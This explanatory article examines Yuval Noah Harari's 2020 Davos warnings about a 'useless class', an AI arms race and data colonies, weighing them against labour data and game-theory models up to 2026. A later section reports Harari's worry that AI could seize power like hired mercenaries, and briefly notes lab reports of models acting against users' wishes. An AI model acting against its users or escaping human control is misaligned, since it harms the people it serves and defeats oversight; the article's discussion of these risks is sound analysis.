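# Yuval Noah Harari's 2020 Davos warning of an AI arms race, a "useless class" and data colonies

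## What Harari said at Davos and how it was received

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who trained in medieval and military history and became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of humankind published in English in 2014. His later books, including *Homo Deus* and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, discuss how artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology might affect human societies.

In January 2020 Harari gave a speech called "How to Survive the 21st Century" at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland. He told the politicians and business leaders there that AI could leave masses of people without economic use, that an AI arms race led by China and the United States had already begun, and that countries left behind could end up as "data colonies". All three claims are still in dispute at the end of 2026. The Forum's video of the speech, *How to survive the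 21st century with Yuval Noah Harari* (2020), runs to 24 minutes. The speech was accompanied by a panel discussion between Harari and Mark Rutte, then prime minister of the Netherlands, led by Bain & Company's chairman, Orit Gadiesh, according to the consultancy's *Davos 2020* (2020).

Most of the evidence dates the speech to Thursday 23 January. The World Economic Forum published the text, Harari's *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), under a photograph it dated to that day, and its *Dispatches from the frontline of the 'war on nature'* (2020) lists the speech among the highlights of day three. The business site Quartz also placed the speech on Thursday in its Friday morning newsletter. But The Sociable's *Hackable humans can become godlike or fall to digital dictators* (2020) says Harari spoke on Wednesday 22 January. This may be a mistake, or he may have given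 the talk twice, since the Forum's video belongs to a series called Betazone while its photograph shows him in the main Congress Hall.

### The argument of the speech

Harari named three threats that he called existential: nuclear war, ecological collapse and technological disruption. His listeners knew about the first two, he said, so he gave most of his time to technology. (A journal later published the speech as Harari's *How to survive the 21st century*, with an abstract that lists the three threats as social upheaval, inequality and digital dictatorship. Those are all parts of the technological threat. Nuclear war and ecological collapse have dropped out.)

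Harari started with work, saying that automation would soon destroy millions of jobs. New jobs would certainly appear, but a 50-year-old truck driver might not manage to become a software engineer or a yoga teacher, and one who did would have to retrain each time the new job changed. People who failed at this would form what Harari called a "useless class". He meant that they would have no value to the economic and political system, not that they would be useless to their friends and family. He thought they would be worse off than exploited workers in the past, because nobody would need them.

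Harari thought AI could repeat the pattern of the nineteenth century, when Britain, Japan and a few other countries industrialised first and then conquered or exploited much of the world. He used "arms race" broadly to mean rivalry between states and their companies over the power that AI gives, with or without weapons. Unless governments acted to share that power, he expected a few high-tech centres to gain great wealth while other countries went bankrupt or became data colonies. A data colony, in his sense, is a country that stays independent on paper while a foreign power controls it through data about its people and leaders.

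Harari said a country like Mexico could go bankrupt once it is cheaper to make textiles or cars in California. He described a data colony as a country where somebody in San Francisco or Beijing holds the medical and personal history of every politician, judge and journalist, including their affairs and corrupt dealings. With enough data, he said, "you don't need to send soldiers" to control a country.

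Harari next warned of digital dictatorships, regimes that monitor everyone all the time. He based this warning on what he called "hacking humans", which means knowing people better than they know themselves and so being able to predict and steer their choices. He asked the audience to imagine North Korea in twenty years, with a biometric bracelet on every wrist and prison for anyone who claps for the leader while feeling angry. He also appealed to his listeners' self-interest. He pointed out that Stalin's state watched the communist elite more closely than anyone else, and said future digital dictatorships would do the same to people like them.

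In his view, even free countries would not escape entirely, because people would hand over more and more decisions to algorithms they could not understand. His main example was finance. He guessed that about one percent of people understood the financial system in 2020, and that within a couple of decades nobody would. He added that philosophers had no models for a life in which algorithms make most decisions, and that armies and corporations might use biotechnology to increase people's intelligence and discipline at the expense of their compassion.

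Harari proposed global rules as the remedy. Almost every country, he said, will insist that it does not want killer robots or genetically engineered babies, but that it must develop them first because it cannot trust its rivals. He argued that it would not matter who won such a race, since humanity as a whole would lose. He denied that global rules would require a world government or the end of national loyalty, and took the football World Cup as his model. France and Croatia compete fiercely, but they can only play because they have agreed on the same rules. He closed by arguing that the liberal order had made war between most neighbours implausible for the first time in history, and that governments were now treating that order like a house that everyone lives in and nobody repairs.

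### How firm the forecasts were

Before turning to remedies, Harari cautioned that he was not making a prophecy: "These are just possibilities. Technology is never deterministic." He pointed out that people had used the same industrial technology to build fascist dictatorships, communist regimes and liberal democracies. This caveat came directly after the passage on engineered humans, but he seems to have meant it for the whole speech, since he went on to speak of "the possibilities I've mentioned" in general.

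It fits some parts of the speech much better than others. Harari made several claims without qualification, including that an AI arms race was already under way.

| Forecast in the 2020 speech | How firmly he put it | Date he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Automation eliminates "millions upon millions" of jobs | Flat: "will" | "Soon" |
| New jobs appear, then change and vanish in their turn | Flat | None |
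| A useless class forms, cut off from a powerful elite | A possibility, for those who fail to adapt | This century |
| An AI arms race, with China and the USA ahead | Flat, in the present tense | Already under way |
| Wealth gathers in a few hubs; other countries go bankrupt or become data colonies | "Likely", unless governments share AI's benefits | None |
| Foreigners hold full personal files on a country's politicians, judges and journalists | A question to the audience | In twenty years (about 2040) |
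| Some companies and governments can "hack" whole populations | Flat | "Soon" |
| North Korea reads its citizens' feelings through bracelets | A scenario to imagine | In twenty years (about 2040) |
| Algorithms tell people where to work and whom to marry | "Might" | The "not-so-distant future" |
| No human being understands the financial system | Flat: "exactly zero" | A couple of decades (about 2040) |
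| The global order collapses | Conditional on continued neglect | After "a few more years" |

Most of the dated claims are about the years around 2040, so nobody can check them yet. Those that say only "soon" have no deadline by which they could be proved wrong. Millions of lost jobs is also not a large number in a world with more than three billion workers, where people change jobs all the time, so that forecast could come true without creating anything like a useless class.

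Little of this was new in 2020. The useless class comes from *Homo Deus*. Harari's *The rise of the useless class* (2017), an excerpt TED published that February, defines it more harshly than he did at Davos, as people without economic, political or even artistic value, who are unemployable as well as unemployed. The excerpt lacks the reassurance about friends and family. His *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an essay published in The Atlantic that October, says a useless class "might emerge" by 2050. The essay also contains much else from the speech, including the North Korean bracelet, the endless cascade of retraining and the idea behind controlling a country without soldiers. Harari's example of that idea was the West Bank, where he argued that surveillance lets surprisingly few Israeli troops control some 2.5 million Palestinians.

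The essay, though, was mainly about power inside countries and whether AI favours dictators over democracies. Its main practical proposal was to regulate who owns data. At Davos, Harari focused on relations between states, so he called for international rules instead.

### Press and critics

The Davos audience seems to have liked Harari's warning. The Forum published his text under a headline that called it a "blistering warning", and a Forum newsletter reposted in Owen's *Top Davos stories; what we know about future jobs; education 4.0* (2020) listed the speech first under "Most shared". Quartz's *Climate strike, going home, and news from elsewhere* (2020) named him the winner of day three for drawing crowds three days running and for "philosophical hard truths". The Sociable took a darker view and argued that some of the predictions were already coming true, citing Chinese surveillance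 and Pentagon research on enhancing soldiers, though none of this coverage tested the forecasts.

In an interview reported in the Axios article *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race*, Harari explained how a race could spread a practice that most countries dislike. If some countries let employers use an AI that analyses an applicant's entire life, and others refused because it is intrusive and discriminatory, companies in the countries that refused would fall behind and press their governments to give way. He called this a race to the bottom and thought it almost guaranteed the worst outcome for privacy. But he also said that "nothing is really inevitable", citing the peaceful end of the Cold War. This was much more hopeful than most of what he had said on stage, and it agrees with his caveat.

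The most thorough attack came in 2022, when Darshana Narayanan, a neuroscientist and evolutionary biologist, argued in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* that Harari is a "science populist", a gifted storyteller who spins sensational tales around scientific facts, leaves out the doubt and promotes false crises. She had checked parts of *Sapiens* with colleagues and found errors. Some were small, such as describing chimpanzees fighting cheetahs, when the two species live in different parts of Africa. Others were more serious, such as the claim that all monkeys and apes have languages. She also quoted Harari's thesis adviser, Steven Gunn, who supposed that Harari had "leapfrogged" expert criticism by asking questions so large that no specialist could call any one part wrong.

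Narayanan's main example of a failed forecast concerns epidemics. In *Homo Deus* Harari wrote that the era when humankind stood helpless before natural epidemics was "probably over", and that major epidemics would probably continue only if people created them in the service of some ruthless ideology. By the time Narayanan wrote, the official death toll from COVID-19 had passed six million, and estimates of the true toll ranged from 12 to 22 million. Harari was wrong on a subject where he had claimed to see the direction of history. But the example poorly supports the charge that he invents crises, because here he was too optimistic.

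Narayanan also counted the fear that AI would take all jobs or rule the world among the false crises. She wrote that algorithms would do neither "anytime soon (if at all)", and argued that Harari, by echoing Silicon Valley's stories, drew attention away from the harm technology companies were already doing. Her criticism does not entirely fit the Davos speech, in which Harari did not say that AI would take all jobs and said that new ones would certainly appear. Her "anytime soon" is also a forecast, made some months before ChatGPT was released.

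Her complaint that he presents speculation as certainty is more convincing. Nobody in 2020 could know that the number of people who understand finance would fall to "exactly zero", and a general disclaimer some minutes later does not make that prediction tentative.

### The clips

A much larger audience encountered Harari through short videos that presented his warnings as goals he supported. After the Forum launched a pandemic recovery programme called the "Great Reset" in June 2020, conspiracy theorists claimed that a global elite had planned the pandemic to take control of the world. Harari was easy to cite as evidence because he had talked about useless people and hackable humans on the Forum's own stage.

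Fact-checkers traced three of the best-known claims:

- In 2022 the YouTube comedian JP Sears presented Harari as a man with a plan to dominate the population by "organism hacking". Logically Facts, in *False* (2022), found that the clips came mainly from an earlier Davos speech, which the Forum's programme lists as *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018). Sears had cut them so that "we", which Harari used for humanity in general, seemed to mean the Forum or the elite. In the full speech Harari warned that a tiny elite might gain this power if nobody regulated the ownership of data.
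- A video that spread in November 2023 had the Forum's "lead adviser" proposing to keep useless people content with drugs and computer games. Malashenko (2023), in *Video Does NOT Show 'Lead Advisor To The World Economic Forum'*, found the source in a conversation of March 2015 between Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which the Edge foundation had published and which had no connection with the Forum. Kahneman had asked about the social side of mass unemployment. Harari answered that he had no solution, and called the drugs and games "just a wild guess".
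- Earlier in 2023 a website reported that a senior Forum adviser wanted AI to rewrite the Bible. Summers (2023), in *Bonkers Bible claim twists author's words*, went back to the interview of 19 May 2023 and found that Harari had only said that AI could write a new Bible, by way of contrast with the printing press, which copies what people give it.

Summers cites a Forum spokesman who said Harari was neither an adviser to the Forum nor an employee, and notes that Harari had only given keynote speeches there in 2018 and 2020.

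The fact-checkers are right about what Harari meant, but his words are easy to quote out of context. In the *Homo Deus* excerpt, he asked what was so sacred about "useless bums" who spend their days on artificial experiences. Readers need the surrounding paragraph to see that he was describing a blow to liberal belief, one he feared.

### From tool to agent

Harari has since dropped an assumption behind his 2020 speech, that AI would obey the people who control it. In the Atlantic essay he wrote that people should fear AI because it would "probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel", and he called it a tool and a weapon that would help the already powerful. At Davos he likewise set aside a robot rebellion as science fiction and said he was talking about far more primitive AI. His scenarios depended on obedient AI, because a dictator can only watch everyone through a system that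 does what the dictator wants, and a foreign power needs the same obedience to run a data colony.

Harari had been less sure earlier, so his later change is partly a return to an older worry. The *Homo Deus* excerpt imagined algorithms that own companies as legal persons and need not obey any human master. It also reported the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a superintelligent AI might exterminate humanity.

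By 2026 that worry had become central. Harari returned to Davos that January for a talk the Forum filmed as *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), and began by saying that AI is an agent and not just another tool. Engineers use "AI agent" to mean a system that makes decisions and takes actions over many steps, unlike a simple chatbot, which only answers questions. Harari uses "agent" more loosely, for anything that decides for itself. He said that a person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or commit murder, but that AI is a knife that can make that choice itself.

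He then told the half-legendary story of a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and divided, and took it for themselves. Harari argued that leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries but do not consider it when they bring in AI to fight their wars.

In the same talk he compared AIs to millions of immigrants who need no visas and would probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States. This is close to the data colony of 2020. It is also in tension with the story of the mercenaries, because an AI that seizes power for itself is no longer a tool of the American or Chinese government. Harari did not say whether he thought AIs were more likely to stay loyal or to seize power.

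In London that October he put more emphasis on the risk of losing control of AI. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) records him saying that humans were still in charge but that wrong decisions could put the world "in the hands of something else" within a very short time. He argued that no less intelligent being is known to control a more intelligent one, just as chickens do not control humans. His dates have also moved from the 2040 or 2050 of the older scenarios. El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports him saying that the world might have crossed some critical thresholds by 2028.

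Making decisions is far from seizing power, and analogies with chickens and Anglo-Saxons do not show that AI would go from one to the other. But the old assumption that AI will always obey also looks weak, because in 2026 AI laboratories reported cases in which their own models acted against users' wishes.

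## Will automation leave people without economic use?

Harari's forecast of a useless class requires only that AI do people's jobs for less money, whether or not it obeys its owners.

### Harari's argument

Harari admits that people have wrongly feared mass unemployment from machines before, but his 2018 Atlantic essay explained why AI might be different. Older machines competed with people mainly in manual skills, so workers could move into jobs that needed thinking. AI also competes with people at thinking, and he knew of no third kind of skill in which humans would always have an edge.

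Not knowing of a third kind doesn't show that there is none. One candidate is being human, which matters to anyone who wants a human nurse, priest or footballer. Harari used chess as his example. For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, a human working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs became so strong that the human partner added nothing, and Harari thought the same could happen in policing, medicine and banking. This is a good reason to doubt that people will always be useful as AI's partners. But grandmasters still make a living from chess, because audiences would rather watch people play.

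Harari argued in *Homo Deus* that AI can take a job without matching all of a person's abilities. A robot hunter-gatherer would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms and bandage wounds, whereas a taxi driver or a cardiologist does specialized work that uses very few human abilities. He later added that networked AIs can all learn something at once. One update about a new disease can reach every AI doctor in the world, so it might make sense to replace all the humans in a profession even if some of them are still better at it.

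Harari thought that most new jobs would demand a lot of expertise, and that people who retrained might have to do so again after only ten years. He thought a useless class might emerge by 2050 because of a shortage of jobs, a lack of relevant education and too little "mental stamina" to keep learning. He gave almost no evidence about stamina beyond remarking that stress is already a global epidemic.

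Harari moves between two arguments without saying which he is relying on. The first is that people cannot adapt fast enough to the jobs that remain. This would harm a 50-year-old much more than a 20-year-old, and governments could reduce the harm with adult education and pensions. The second is that AI will eventually do every job better, which would leave people with nothing to retrain for.

Harari took numbers from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model extended those labels to 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne were estimating what computers might technically be able to do in perhaps a decade or two, and they said explicitly that they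 were not predicting how many jobs would be lost. Harari restated their estimates as a forecast with a date, giving a 99% probability that telemarketers and insurance underwriters will lose their jobs by 2033, and 97% for cashiers.

The estimate has not held up well. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, rather than treating everyone in an occupation as the same, and estimated that 9% of jobs were automatable. Most people in supposedly automatable jobs also do tasks that are hard to automate. Thirteen of Harari's twenty years have now passed without anything like the loss of half of all jobs. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations also looks odd, since their model gave heavy-truck drivers a 79% chance of being automatable and developers of software applications about 4%.

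### The economists' reply

David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that people notice the tasks machines take over and overlook the ones that become more valuable as a result. Cheaper output can also raise demand enough to keep people employed. The number of cash machines in the United States roughly quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, yet the number of bank tellers rose slightly between 1980 and 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and had tellers sell financial products.

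New kinds of work also appear. Autor and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had jobs of a kind that did not exist in 1940. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) that, for forty years after the Second World War, new tasks for American workers appeared roughly as fast as automation removed old ones. But after 1987 automation sped up and new tasks arrived more slowly. Past experience therefore gives Harari's critics good reason to expect new work, but it is rather weak evidence that there will be enough.

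None of this addresses Harari's second argument, in which AI also does the new tasks better. The reply is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith applied it to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Training and running AI models takes computing power, or compute, mostly from specialised chips in data centres. As long as compute is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave the other tasks to people.

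In an example with invented numbers, an hour of compute can make 10 units of product A or 4 of product B, while a person can make 1 unit of A or 2 of B in an hour. Every unit sells for $10. The AI makes more of either product, but an hour of compute brings in $100 making A and only $40 making B, so while compute is scarce its owner uses it for A. The person makes B and earns $20 an hour.

Now suppose anyone can buy as much compute as they like for $1 an hour. Competition pushes the price of B down to $0.25, the cost of making it with compute. The person still makes two units of B an hour, so they earn at most $0.50.

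Comparative advantage secures people work but not a living wage. Prices have fallen along with wages, so $0.50 still buys two units of B, and it buys five units of A where the old wage bought two. But people also need housing, food and energy, which depend on land and power that the owners of data centres want too. If rent stays at $1,000 a month, someone earning $0.50 an hour would have to work 2,000 hours to pay it, and a month has fewer than 750.

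Restrepo reached a similar result in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), which models an economy where AI can do all valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the compute that could replace the worker, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. People could still live well if they owned some of the compute or if governments shared out the proceeds. This fits the reply that Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese company Huawei, gave Harari, that job loss is a problem of distribution. But people would be living on something other than their work, which is close to what Harari means by economic uselessness.

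### Jobs and pay up to December 2026

Overall U.S. job figures show no sign of a useless class. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add 86,000. But the economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that job growth had averaged 47,000 a month over three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment from rising while net immigration is near zero.

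Unemployment could stay low while a "useless class" grew, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the share of all adults with a job at 59.3%, but that figure counts pensioners and students among the adults, so it falls as the population ages. The share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work is a better test. In 2025 it was above 80%, close to its highest level since 2001.

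Labour's share of income looks worse for workers. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, which would make 2026 the first year below half since records began in 1929. That fits Harari's fear of wealth concentrating among owners, but it is weak evidence for a useless class, because the share has been falling on and off since about 1970 and the people receiving it still have jobs.

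The clearest signs of trouble are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers a month. It sorts occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and follows employment from before the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 until June 2026. In France, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues), published by the Banque de France in October 2026, tracks permanent contracts, and *IA générative* (Costa, 2026) reports the detailed figures. Statistics Canada used labour force surveys going back to 2006 for the study described in CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026).

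| Change since late 2022 | Jobs more exposed to AI | Jobs less exposed to AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: employment, ages 22–25 | Down 11% | Up 10% | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
| France: permanent hires, ages 21–29 | Down 28% | Down 7.5% | Costa |
| Canada: hiring rate, ages 15–29 | From 3.2% to 3% | From 4% to 3.3% | CityNews |

In the American data, employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers (89 divided by 110 is about 0.81). The gap was 15% a year earlier. It comes mostly from employers hiring fewer people rather than firing more. It appears in jobs where AI mainly replaces human tasks, while employment is flat or rising in jobs where AI mainly assists workers. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

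Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study flawed. One rival explanation is higher interest rates. Another, reported by Dobson (2026) in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, is that working from home gives firms less reason to hire young people. The gap remains after controlling for both, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is therefore probably part of the explanation, but nobody knows how large a part.

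In France the fall amounts to some 75,000 fewer permanent hires of young people a year in the exposed occupations. But young people are also leaving those occupations less often, with departures down 23%, against 6% in the least exposed jobs. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Their findings therefore look more like a slowdown in hiring young people than a shrinking workforce.

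In Canada, youth hiring fell further in jobs with little exposure to AI, which does not fit the pattern. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, pointed to American tariffs and swings in immigration as alternative explanations. The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployed people have had more difficulty getting work in highly exposed occupations since 2019, though ChatGPT cannot explain the early part of that period because it was not released until late 2022.

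Employers' expectations are also inconclusive. The Banque de France (2026) found in a survey of twelve euro-area countries that manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, perhaps because growing firms adopt new technology sooner. But Genre and Parpais report that French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

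Meanwhile, AI's ability to do paid work is improving very fast. Mazeika and colleagues' *Remote Labor Index* (2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Fable model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. AI could not necessarily do 41% of freelancers' jobs, because each project comes with a written brief, while much of an actual job consists of finding out what the client or the boss wants. Still, employment figures from even a year ago reflect the effects of much weaker systems.

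### The truck driver and the software engineer

Of the two jobs in Harari's Davos example, truck driving has so far been safer than software engineering.

In *Homo Deus* Harari mocked experts who had listed truck driving in 2004 as a job that computers could not take over in the foreseeable future. Ten years later, he wrote, Google and Tesla were making it happen. The American company Aurora began running driverless trucks commercially, between Dallas and Houston, only in the spring of 2025, and it planned to have a fleet of hundreds by the end of 2026. The United States has about two million heavy-truck drivers. Transport and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs in November 2026, but that category includes warehouse staff, couriers and airline crews. The biggest recent blow to American truckers came in 2023, when the freight company Yellow, which had about 30,000 employees, collapsed for reasons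 unrelated to driverless trucks.

Software has changed much more. Anthropic's AI wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic is not a typical employer, and its engineers still have jobs, though they increasingly direct and review the AI's work. But INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, found that employment in computer programming had fallen over two years in both France and the United States while the value the industry produced was rising. This is the best evidence so far for the mechanism Harari described, an industry that grows while needing fewer people. Part of the fall may still be due to firms hiring too many people during the pandemic. In Canada, the hiring rate in coding jobs dropped from 2.5% to 1.9% between 2022 and 2026, but it had been above 5% around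 2020 and 2021.

Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and graduate programmes lost 27% of their students in two years, according to National Student Clearinghouse data in Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). The decline may show students adapting to automation in good time, which Harari doubted people could do, but choosing a different degree at 18 is far easier than changing careers at 50. Students who avoid programming also still have to guess which other profession will last.

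Harari also wrote in his 2018 essay that human intelligence would probably far exceed computers' in numerous fields for "at least a few more decades". For a lot of desk work, that was wrong within eight years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which AI matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks, and the freelance results have improved enormously since then. People are still well ahead in much physical work. Manual skill is one of the safer sources of employment for now, although Harari assumed that machines had already mastered it and were moving on to cognitive skills.

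This also changes who is at risk. Loupia (2026), in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA*, reports that women hold nearly 63% of the 4.5 million French jobs most exposed to generative AI, compared with 49.5% of all jobs. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the list, so a bookkeeper would be a better example today than a truck driver.

The early arrival of capable AI does not show that the "useless class" will come early too. Unemployment is still 4% even though AI can already do so much. Perhaps replacing workers is harder than Harari thought, even when AI can do their tasks, or perhaps firms are slow to adopt it. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French treasury (DG Trésor), favours neither explanation. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect on employment, because the technology is too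 new and firms still make only modest use of it.

### What would settle it

Counting layoffs will not be enough, partly because companies sometimes blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons, as DG Trésor notes. Researchers would have to spend years following people who lost work in exposed occupations to see whether they found other jobs, and at what pay. A Brookings research review describes an estimate by Manning and Aguirre (2026) of which groups would be most able to adapt after losing a job to AI, but the estimate was made in advance and does not show what happened to them.

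Such studies need a fair comparison, because losing a job did lasting damage long before AI. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs when their firms got into trouble were still earning about 25% less several years later. If workers who lose jobs to AI do about as badly, the problem is an old one, possibly on a larger scale. Harari would be right if many of them never worked again even after retraining, and if the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work kept falling through economic booms as well as recessions.

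The young people whom employers are not hiring now are the first group to watch. If they are working in other occupations at similar pay by their thirties, the economists' account of new work will have held for them. The test of the argument from comparative advantage is whether wages start to fall with the price of the compute that could do the same job. Neither result can come quickly, because until about a year ago the best AI agents could do almost none of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

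## Is there an AI arms race, and does it prevent regulation?

Harari's claim about an arms race is easier to check than his warning of a useless class, because he said in 2020 that the race had already begun. He also claimed in Davos that China and the United States had no serious third competitor, and that countries in a race lose any hope of regulating the most dangerous uses of AI, so humanity loses no matter which country wins. Even if there is a race, he could be wrong that it prevents regulation.

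### The debate with Ren Zhengfei

On 21 January 2020, two days before the speech, Harari discussed the arms race on stage with Ren Zhengfei, whose company, Huawei, had been on an American trade blacklist since 2019. The transcript, Huawei's *Ren Zhengfei and Yuval Noah Harari at Davos* (2020), explains his view more fully than the speech does.

Harari described an "imperial arms race" between China, where the state carries out surveillance, and the United States, where companies do. He thought the real rivals were Beijing and San Francisco, because people in Washington did not fully understand what was happening. But he added that San Francisco was moving closer to Washington because it needed the government's backing.

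An audience member objected that AI in China seemed entirely civilian, and asked how this differed from ordinary commercial competition. Harari answered that there is no clear border between commerce and conquest. This is historically fair, since a trading company conquered much of India for Britain. But his broad use of "arms race" makes the claim very hard to refute, because almost any competition between large American and Chinese technology firms would count. The more important question is whether the rivalry makes governments and companies take risks they would otherwise refuse.

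Ren disagreed with most of this. He remembered how much people feared the atomic bomb when he was a child, but nuclear technology later provided electricity and radiation therapy. He expected people to use AI mostly for good too, and thought governments could redistribute the wealth it created. He called American fears excessive. He said China was "just a toddler" in the science and computing that AI needs, and the United States felt uncomfortable because it had got used to being the champion. He also didn't expect the world to split into two technology systems, because there is only one scientific truth and discoveries spread everywhere.

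Ren had an obvious interest in calming American fears, and the toddler remark is now out of date, since Chinese companies make the best AI models that anyone can download. He was partly right about science, because ideas have spread fast enough to keep those companies close behind American ones. But shared science doesn't guarantee access to supplies, and the US government has spent years trying to keep the best chips out of China.

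Harari said the Cold War rivals managed to agree on rules because everybody knew that nobody could win an all-out nuclear war. But many people think, and he believed with some reason, that "you can win an AI arms race", which makes the temptation to race much bigger.

### Two reasons to race

Temptation differs from the motive in Harari's speech. He imagined governments that dislike killer robots but build them because "we can't trust our rivals". The two motives call for different remedies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Countries A and B each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers measure how good each result is for A, and B faces the same choice.

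| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4 | 1 |
| A races | 3 (distrust) or 5 (temptation) | 2 |

Suppose first that racing alone is worth 3. A would then rather show restraint if B does too, and races only for fear of ending up with 1. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one half, so trust is enough to stop the race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

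Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, which is 1 more than restraint whatever the value of p. Even if A is certain that B will keep its promise, A does better by breaking its own. Both countries therefore race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and only enforcement gets them out of it, through a penalty that outweighs the gain from racing. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to be greater than 2. Countries that deal with each other for years can also punish a cheat by starting to race themselves, but they still have to find out about the cheating.

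Harari told Axios that the Cold War ended peacefully because America had persuaded enough people to trust it. Building trust is a remedy for distrust between rivals, but it would do little to stop a country that is tempted to get ahead even when it trusts the others.

The numbers also raise a problem for his claim that it doesn't matter who wins. If a side that races alone really gets 5 and the other gets 1, the total is 6 instead of 8. The world is worse off, but the winner is better off than under mutual restraint. Everyone loses only if the prize is worth less than it appears, for instance because the winner cannot control the AI it has built. Persuading leaders of that would be a third remedy, alongside trust and enforcement.

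Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a formal model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI and can skimp on safety to get there sooner. More teams and more hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Surprisingly, the danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. This complicates arms control, because inspectors who can prove that a country is keeping its promises may also reveal how close it is to winning.

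### The case against race language

Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivals' military spending grows by more than 10% a year, when 4 or 5% is normal. One outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described the rivalry as an "adoption competition" that the military making the best use of AI will win.

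Spending on military AI has been growing much faster than the defence budget as a whole. The Pentagon's AI request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year, according to Transformer's 2026 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But Wallace's test concerns total military spending, so Scharre's point stands.

It does not apply to Harari's broader claim, however, much of which Scharre accepts. He too points to the industrial revolution, after which Europe made 62% of the world's manufactured goods by 1900 and controlled over 80% of its land by 1914. He also worries that fear of falling behind will lead armies to skimp on testing. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Its developers, pressed for time, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.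 They were rushing to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a foreign rival, so armies evidently skimp on testing even without a race.

Other critics think talk of an AI race is itself harmful. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that either an actual race or talk of one might lead companies and governments to neglect safety or come into conflict. Transformer's article, which draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, argues that American technology companies have used the race narrative for their own ends. In 2017, for example, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

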